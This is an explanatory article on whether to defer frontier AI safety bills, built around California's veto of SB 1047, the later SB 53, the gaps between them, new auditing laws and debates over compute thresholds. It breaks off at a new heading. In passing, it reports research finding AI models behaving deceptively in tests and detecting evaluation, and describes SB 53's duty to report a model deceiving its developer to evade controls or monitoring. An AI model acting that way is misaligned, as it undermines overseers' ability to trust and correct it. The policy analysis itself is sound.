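# Whether to delay AI safety legislation, and how often postponed bills pass later

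## What does it mean to delay an AI safety bill?

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that would put safety duties on companies developing the most capable AI models. It differs from a bill about a particular use of AI, such as screening job applicants. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws. In early December 2026, the US Congress had several proposals before it but had passed none.

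Lawmakers with such a bill in front of them can pass it or put it off, and there are more ways of putting a bill off than the word "delay" suggests. Some leave the bill where it was, ready for a vote next month. Others kill it, and its supporters have to start over with a new bill. "Deferral" covers all of these: any decision that leaves a bill without legal force for now. (Americans also talk of "tabling" a bill, meaning to set it aside. In Britain and Canada the same word means to introduce one.)

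### Which models the bills cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. That definition is too vague for a statute, because a company needs to know whether the law will apply, preferably before it starts training. Legislators have mostly settled on measuring the computation used to train a model, which can be counted, because more computation has tended to produce more capable models. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law applies.

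California's law, SB 53, is a convenient example. Its text, archived online by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one with broad training data, general-purpose output and a wide range of possible tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A machine doing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to do 10^26.

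Later training counts towards the total. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. Neither figure alone reaches the threshold, but the sum is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies.

SB 53 also has a revenue threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but would not have to write a safety framework. Because fixed thresholds become outdated, the law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

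### The usual duties

The three state laws share a template of definitions, thresholds and requirements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). One account of the duties therefore covers all three, with differences noted where they arise.

These laws target very large harms. Under SB 53, a risk counts as "catastrophic" if it is material and foreseeable and if, in a single incident, a frontier model could help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

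The central duty is to publish a safety framework, a written account of how the developer tests for such risks and what it does when it finds them. Under SB 53, the framework must explain, among other things, which capabilities the company would treat as dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The company writes the framework itself and violates the law if it doesn't follow it. Large developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, though the California legislature found their reporting uneven. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* presents SB 53 as an attempt to make voluntary commitments enforceable by the state.

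Incident reporting is the duty to tell the government when something has gone badly wrong, for example when a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

Whistleblower protection bars a company from silencing or punishing staff who report danger. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

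Requirements for outside audits are newer. California requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but it does not require an audit. Illinois requires an annual outside audit of large developers' compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, identifies Illinois as the first state to require an audit.

Penalties are small compared with the revenue of the companies covered. California caps them at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

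The last item on the list is the power to order a company to correct a fault, restrict a model or stop running it. SB 53 gives no official that power, but several proposals from 2026 would. A House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended a similar emergency power for the state, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

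### How a bill lapses

A pending bill expires at the end of the legislative session in which it was introduced. Each Congress begins on 3 January of an odd-numbered year and ends on 3 January two years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)*. The present one ends on 3 January 2027. California's legislature also has two-year sessions, which end on 30 November, as CSQ's *How the Three-Part California Legislative Session Works* (2022) explains, so the 2025–26 session is already over.

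A bill has to get through every stage in the table below within that time. The details for Congress come from the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), and most of the details for California come from the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*.

| Stage | US Congress | California |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | The chair picks which bills get a hearing and a vote | Policy committee, then the Appropriations Committee if the bill costs the state money |
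| Vote in the first chamber | House: a simple majority, or two-thirds under a faster procedure. Senate: a simple majority, but usually 60 of 100 votes first to end debate | 21 of 40 senators or 41 of 80 Assembly members; 27 or 54 if the bill needs money or takes effect at once |
| Second chamber | The same steps again, until both chambers agree on identical text | The same steps again; the first chamber must accept any changes |
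| Signature | The president has 10 days, not counting Sundays | The governor normally has 12 days |
| Overriding a veto | Two-thirds of those voting in each chamber | Two-thirds of each chamber, within 60 days |

A bill can stop at any of these points without anyone voting against it. Committees in Congress receive far more bills than they can take up. A bill that clears committee joins a list of bills eligible for a floor vote, and many on that list never get one. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer of 2026, and none had reached the floor by mid-September.

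A bill's progress does not carry over from one Congress to the next. In December 2010, with a Congress about to end, the Office of Senator Bingaman's *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed* (2010) told constituents that even bills that had passed out of committee would be dead unless a member reintroduced them. A member can easily reintroduce the same text, but the bill gets a new number, goes back to committee, and may face a different chair and members. For counting how often failed bills return, a revived bill is one from a later session that has the same main aim as a bill that failed, whether or not the wording is the same.

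### Five ways to put a bill off

A veto kills a bill unless the legislature overrides it. Overrides are rare in Congress, and "extremely rare" in California according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*. In practice, a vetoed idea returns only as a new bill, as happened when California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

A committee can shelve a bill without formally rejecting it. In Congress, the chair can simply leave the bill off the agenda. In California, the Appropriations Committee can hold it on the Suspense File. *Lifecycle of a Bill*, Housing California's guide for advocates, describes this step. A bill shelved in the first spring of a two-year session may still have time to pass, but one shelved in the final weeks does not.

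Lawmakers can also send the question to a study group and wait for its report. The study doesn't advance the bill, which stays in committee as the session runs out or may already have died, but a later bill can draw on the report. SB 53 cites the findings of an expert working group on frontier models. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how the bill's author added them to the text about a month after the final report came out.

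Legislators can also pass a bill but give it a later start date. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Illinois's governor signed that state's law in July 2026. Most of it starts in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Until then, the audit requirement binds nobody, just as if the bill had been shelved. Unlike a requirement in a shelved bill, however, it will start without another vote unless legislators vote to stop it.

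Fifth, Congress can bar states from applying their own AI laws for a period, typically with the argument that a single federal law should replace them. State legislatures could still pass AI bills, but those within the scope of the ban would have no force while it lasted. The ban can also suspend existing state laws, so it can defer duties that companies have begun to carry out.

### Preemption and sunset clauses

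The legal term for that last device is preemption, which means that federal law displaces state law. It rests on the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes two forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation contains language that displaces state law. It is implied when there is no such language but the state law conflicts with federal law, for instance because nobody could obey both.

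Congress can set a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling that they may not. Three House members chose a floor in the outline for a frontier AI bill that they published in November 2026; one of them calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States can do the same to cities and counties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but it overrides local rules from 2025 onwards on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

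A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Lawmakers can attach one to a duty or to a ban. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members released in June 2026, would preempt, or displace, state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Unless Congress reauthorized the ban, it would then expire and the states would get their powers back.

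### The choice

Lawmakers who defer a bill give up an existing text for one that nobody has written yet. The later law may be better drafted, but it may also never pass, because the session ends, the votes are no longer there, or a governor objects again. Developers would then go without the bill's duties indefinitely, apart from any that another government imposes or that they take on by choice. Even if a later law passes, the same gap exists between the date the deferred bill would have taken effect and the date its successor does. For example, if the first would have started on 1 January 2027 and the second starts on 1 January 2029, the gap lasts two years.

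## What happened when California vetoed its bill and tried again?

California is the best place to measure that gap because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one frontier AI bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed another with the same main aim, SB 53, exactly a year later. Both texts are public, so it is fairly easy to see which duties came back, which did not, and how long developers went without them.

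### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered versions of those models that were fine-tuned (trained further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

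Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down fully, and publish a "safety and security protocol", another name for a safety framework. A full shutdown meant halting training and switching off every copy the developer controlled.

Before releasing a model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and testing, the developer also had to check whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

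Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, file a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior executive, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that ran very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model and find out whether the customer planned to train one. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's detailed rules.

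The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. In August, Wiener amended it heavily in response to industry advice. He removed a planned state agency and the threat of perjury charges, and he lowered the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care". One change made the bill stricter. Audits would have started in 2028 under an earlier version, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final text has them starting in 2026. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9 the next day.

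The bill divided AI researchers and companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, supported it. LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed it. OpenAI also opposed the bill, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended version's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Democratic state legislators had passed the bill, but several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it.

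### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and training cost and ignored how people used them. In his veto message to the Senate, he wrote that it did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He also warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so a law about large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted any law to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

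Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting to protect the public. He wanted safety protocols and severe, clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

These reasons imply opposite changes to the bill, which should cover more models if small ones can be dangerous but fewer if strict rules for basic functions are a waste. Wiener made this point in his office's reply, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, and added that he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to change the bill. If he was right that it came too late, part of the year's delay was due to the governor's timing, not to better evidence.

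The complaint about use is also weaker than it looks. SB 1047 dealt with mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and similar harms, and a model's ability to contribute to them depends on what it can do for its most malicious user. A model used mostly to draft emails may still be able to help someone make a pathogen. Sorting systems by use is much better suited to a law about hiring software. Newsom did have a point about cost, though, because a developer whose large model turned out to be harmless would still have had to pay for the protocol and the audits.

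### The expert working group

In September 2024, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to advise the state: Li, who co-directs an AI institute at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The reviewers of the panel's draft included Bengio, and the result was not especially favorable to waiting, even though the choice of Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, might suggest that Newsom picked the panel to justify his veto.

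The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any particular bill. It set out eight principles, summed up as "trust but verify". It recommended requiring developers to publish more about their models, protecting whistleblowers, giving outside researchers legal protection when they test models, and setting up a system for reporting harms after release. It called thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and said the state should be able to change them as the technology changed.

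Bommasani and colleagues began their discussion of timing with the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international panel of experts led by Bengio. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but if it waits for strong evidence, capabilities may jump before it has time to prepare. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues favored rules that produce evidence. A duty to report incidents, for example, is worth having whether the risk proves large or small, because the state would learn which from the reports.

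They also counted simulations, theory and comparisons with other industries as evidence, not only harm that has already happened. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. They concluded from the history of the internet that early design choices are hard to undo, even after the risks become plain, so governments should use the early periods when they can still influence those choices. Their example of what happens without disclosure was the tobacco industry, where companies suppressed independent research, which eventually led to expensive litigation.

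This is a good argument for passing a light law early. It helps less in deciding whether to pass a heavier one, because a company can disclose that a model is dangerous and release it anyway.

The report also listed what had changed since the veto. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Researchers had found more cases of models behaving deceptively in tests and detecting that they were being tested. Most of what California learned by waiting strengthened the case for regulating frontier models. One finding supported Newsom's doubts about thresholds, because developers were getting better results by using more computation when a model answers a question, and training computation captures only part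 of that improvement.

### How SB 53 became law

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, more than two months before the experts' draft came out, and added their findings later. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, ending a lobbying battle with companies including OpenAI and Meta, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), a news report reposted on a blog. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

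The table compares SB 1047 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations; the heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety framework | Required before training starts; must be specific enough for an outsider to check compliance | Required of large developers, which must publish and follow it; no test of how specific it is |
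| Shutdown ability | Required before training starts | Not required |
| Audits | Every year, with a published report | Not required; large developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; no release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm; the state can sue for damages | No duty of care and no limit on release; a ban on misleading statements about risk |
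| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; most categories require actual harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees generally, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, then up to 30%, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, whether or not it causes harm |

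The change to incident reporting goes beyond the deadlines. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. SB 53 counts stolen weights as a critical incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so the state may not learn of a theft in time to act.

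SB 53 does require developers to report one kind of near miss that SB 1047 did not single out. A developer must report when its model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, as long as the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $100 million on computation for training would have faced a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. But SB 1047 would have reserved its large fines for violations that caused or threatened damage. A developer that only failed to publish its protocol would have risked a court order but no set fine, whereas SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for the same failure.

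SB 53 narrowed coverage in one way and widened it in another. A company with $300 million in revenue that spent $150 million training a model above the threshold would have had every duty under SB 1047, but has only the lighter ones under SB 53. But SB 53 explicitly counts later training towards the threshold, while SB 1047 left unclear whether to add it to the original run.

The new law also added a requirement that large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. SB 1047 would have required developers to send the attorney general a broader risk assessment, but only once a year after the first filing.

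### How long the gap lasted

Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, unless they set another date or carry an urgency clause, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). SB 1047 had no urgency clause and set later dates for only some provisions, so the rest would have taken effect on 1 January 2025. The gaps below run to early December 2026 where California still has no substitute.

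| SB 1047 provision | Would have begun | Substitute in California | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 year |
| Incident reports | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026, narrower | 1 year |
| Whistleblower protection | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026, narrower | 1 year |
| Shutdown ability | 1 January 2025 | None | 23 months so far |
| Duty of care and limit on release | 1 January 2025 | None | 23 months so far |
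| Customer checks at computing clusters | 1 January 2025 | None | 23 months so far |
| Yearly audits | 1 January 2026 | None | 11 months so far |
| Fines on developers for harmful violations | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026, smaller | None |

The veto therefore delayed three of these provisions by a year, and four others have still not become law.

The year without a safety framework law probably mattered less than it appears from the table, since the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. SB 1047 tied its framework requirement to the start of training, so that requirement would probably not have covered models that developers had finished training in 2024, although the release rules would have. In 2025, California mainly lacked a general requirement that companies report incidents and the power to hold them to their frameworks. Developers released many frontier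 models that year, but the number of releases doesn't show how much the missing requirements mattered.

### The auditing laws of September 2026

Newsom signed two more bills on 9 September 2026. Both concern independent audits, the most conspicuous duty missing from SB 53. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that his office described them as the first safeguards of their kind in the country.

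SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

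Neither restored the audit duty. SB 813 explicitly does not require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The bill may still put some pressure on companies, since a court can consider a proper audit when hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm.

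CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the bill's earlier versions, which were more ambitious. In the first, private bodies would have certified models as safe, and in a lawsuit, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A later version created a state commission on AI safety, which would have written both minimum standards and more demanding ones, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. Amendments on 24 August 2026 removed the commission and the standards and made clear that audits were voluntary. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, welcomed these changes in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill. OpenAI, one of its members, publicly supported both bills.

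AB 1405 was also delayed. The Government Operations Agency estimated that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1405*, 2025), and the bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025 (LegiScan, *Legislative Research*). It passed a year later, within the same two-year session, so its author did not have to reintroduce it.

The Business Software Alliance's strongest objection was that California was setting up a system for approving auditors before deciding which companies needed an audit. That is true, but requiring audits first has problems too. SB 1047 would have made audits compulsory from 1 January 2026 and given the state until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for them, so the first audits could have taken place before those rules existed.

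Independence is also hard to arrange. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate a security incident involving OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Under SB 813, a verifier may take a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

The delay may eventually give California better audits than SB 1047 would have, but the legislature still has to pass a law requiring them.

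### SB 53 in its first year

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). A large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law, but Fortune described an investigation only as a possibility.

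Part of the argument was about what OpenAI's framework meant. The Midas Project said that if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. SB 1047 would have addressed this problem by requiring protocols to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 lets the company choose its framework's wording and change it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

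Little other evidence is available yet for judging the law. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymized summaries of incidents and whistleblower complaints are due from 1 January 2027. A low number of known violations in 2026 would therefore be very weak evidence of compliance.

### Better knowledge or political compromise?

The working group clearly influenced SB 53. The law's opening findings repeat five of the report's eight principles almost word for word, and the report recommended the law's main duties (publication, whistleblower protection and incident reporting). The clause on deceptive models also fits evidence that had built up since the veto. It is reasonable to credit these parts of the law at least partly to better knowledge, although SB 1047 already had versions of all three main duties.

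Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as "key instruments to increase transparency". The legislature copied that sentence into the findings of SB 53 but left out third-party evaluations. There was a respectable technical reason to hesitate, since Bommasani and colleagues described current methods for evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc", but they recommended outside evaluation anyway. The omission therefore looks much more like a concession than a conclusion drawn from the research.

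The smaller fines are even harder to attribute to new knowledge. None of the report's eight principles concerns the size of penalties, and Newsom had asked for severe consequences. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

SB 53 also did not resolve Newsom's central objection. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, with no test of how anyone uses the model. It adds a test of the developer's revenue, which has even less to do with use. The law also does not cover the small, specialized models he had warned about; the legislature wrote only that they might need further legislation one day. If selecting models by size had been the decisive flaw in SB 1047, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. One could reply that a crude threshold does less harm when the duties are light. That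 is a fair defense of SB 53, but it implies that the real problem was the weight of SB 1047's duties.

SB 53 is less adaptable than SB 1047 in one respect, even though Newsom had called adaptability "critical" and the experts had agreed. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the compute threshold by regulation every year. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new threshold, and the legislature has to pass another bill to adopt it.

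Compromise had some benefit. After the veto, Wiener's realistic choice was between a weaker law and no law, and the weaker law became part of the template that New York and Illinois share. SB 1047 might have met more resistance elsewhere, or companies might have fought it in court. Newsom's position in 2024 was different because he could have signed a finished bill.

He has since moved some way back towards it. In November 2026 he recommended mandatory safety standards and an emergency power to shut down AI models. That power would go further than SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down but let no official order a shutdown without going to court. If the legislature passes such a bill in 2027, it would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, three years after SB 1047 would have required developers to have that ability.

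## Should lawmakers wait until they know more?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for a law with a better empirical basis. Members of Congress, investors, think-tank researchers and academics have also argued for delay. They give different reasons, so a rebuttal to one often doesn't answer another.

### Regulators don't yet know what to measure

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in a federal executive order that President Trump has since revoked, while the EU AI Act uses 10^25. If training computation is a poor guide to danger, these laws will burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

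The amount of computation used to train a model was once a fairly good guide to its capabilities. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why regulators liked this measure. Large training runs needed scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so governments could see who was attempting them. Researchers had also found "scaling laws", which let them roughly predict a model's performance from the computation and data used to train it.

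Then developers found that they could get better answers by using more computation during inference, which is when a model runs. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. This extra computation doesn't add to the training total.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for the size of the effect. He cites research suggesting that ten times more inference computation often improves performance as much as three to ten times more training computation. Counting in powers of ten, that gives roughly:

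effective training computation = actual training computation + 0.7 × extra inference computation

A model trained with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold, but run with 10,000 (10^4) times the usual inference computation should perform roughly like one trained with 10^26.8 operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). That is about six times the threshold, but SB 53 would still treat the model as small because only 10^24 operations were used to train it.

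The formula is crude. Extra inference helps most with problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time. Ord also points out that many methods reach a plateau, after which more computation achieves nothing. But developers have been pushing the plateau back. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that some models now keep improving with far more computation per task than they used in training. A safety tester with an ordinary budget could therefore miss what a model can do for someone with a large one. This is a problem for any law that relies on testing models for danger, whatever its threshold.

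Besides inference, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses two other ways around a threshold: distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate a more capable one, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. It also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

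Some of the best-known models have already followed this pattern. The research group Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it had concentrated on the later stages of training, but expected the next flagship model to use more again. In December 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning. Another user replied that the statement covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones may have used more.

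If those figures are right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if even one of its models met that definition, but the rules for individual frontier models wouldn't apply to the rest.

The people who make this argument are right about the technology, but that doesn't show that lawmakers should wait. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that computation and cost can be poor proxies for risk. They reply that nothing better may be available until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well, and that how much a mistake matters depends on what the law requires. If a registration rule covers a harmless model by accident, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork.

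That answers the complaint about harmless models the law covers, but not the one about dangerous models it misses. Still, missing a dangerous model leaves the public no worse off than having no law, unless people wrongly assume the law covers it.

A stronger argument against waiting is that it has not produced a better measure of what models can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use pretraining loss, among other measurements, to set limits on their models. Pretraining loss is roughly a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic the next month in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks to basing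 a limit on loss, which leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. If the people who build these models are still debating what to measure, a legislature that waits for them to agree could wait a long time.

Lawmakers can also rely less on a single number. Under the EU AI Act, as Caputo explains, passing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models that developers have trained to benefit from heavy inference, though he concedes that this would complicate the law. He is more doubtful about counting inference itself towards the threshold, because whether the law covers a model would then depend on how someone uses it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) concludes that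 training thresholds remain useful for a first screening but aren't enough on their own.

The argument therefore doesn't justify delaying reporting duties. It is still a valid objection to any rule that would ban a model only because of how much computation was used to train it. It is also a good reason to let an agency change the threshold without a new bill, which SB 53 doesn't do.

### Early rules are hard to undo and favor large firms

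Much of the cost of complying with a law is the same for small and large companies. A $2 million annual audit, for example, would be 5% of revenue for a company with $40 million in annual revenue and 0.02% for one with $10 billion. The large company can afford the audit, and once its smaller rivals have given up, it has a reason to defend the rule.

Lin, a Stanford security researcher, wrote in the newspaper article *California's AI safety bill is under fire*, before the veto, that AI companies and their trade associations had made the point about start-ups against SB 1047. Bailey (2024) added in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* that rules that slow AI down also slow its use in drug discovery and the treatment of rare diseases. This harm is easier to overlook because the people who die as a result never appear in an incident report.

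In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that rules accumulate because an agency can very easily add another disclosure form or impact assessment, while few people have a strong reason to remove the old ones. His example was an order from Newsom that made would-be state contractors document all their uses of generative AI. He also thought SB 1047 was too broad for anyone to examine properly. Its requirement that data centers identify their customers was a major policy in its own right, but it got almost no public debate.

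The worry about small companies has a fairly simple answer, which is to exempt them, as SB 1047 did by training cost and SB 53 does, for its heavier duties, by revenue. Under a revenue threshold like SB 53's, the $40 million company in the example wouldn't have to pay for the audit. Bailey also lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among SB 1047's opponents, which would be a strange position if they had expected the bill to protect them from competition. (This is weak evidence, since a company may oppose a rule that hurts it even if its rivals would suffer more.)

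However, a law that exempts start-ups could exempt one with a dangerous model. Caputo expects many more companies to produce frontier models if capability no longer depends on enormous training runs, and some of those companies may have little revenue.

Legislatures can amend a law after passing it, and Lin argued that signing SB 1047 would have made amendments easier to negotiate. Companies that disliked a flawed law would have had good reason to help fix it, whereas a veto would give them what they wanted and leave them little incentive to work on a replacement. He noted that Anthropic had asked for specific changes and got many of them, while most other companies seemed to have opposed the bill on principle.

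Later events only partly fit Lin's prediction. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53, but Newsom signed it a year after vetoing its predecessor, so the veto didn't settle the matter in the industry's favor.

Ball's criticism doesn't really support waiting either. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into separate efforts on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. If a bill's main fault is its size, lawmakers can pass a smaller one, possibly in the same session.

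Bailey's argument about delayed benefits is harder to answer, but it applies only to rules that delay benefits. A duty to report an accident within 15 days doesn't hold up a new medicine, but a ban on releasing certain models might. The case for caution still holds for rules of that kind, and anyone who proposes one has to show that the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits it delays.

### A weak law gives false assurance

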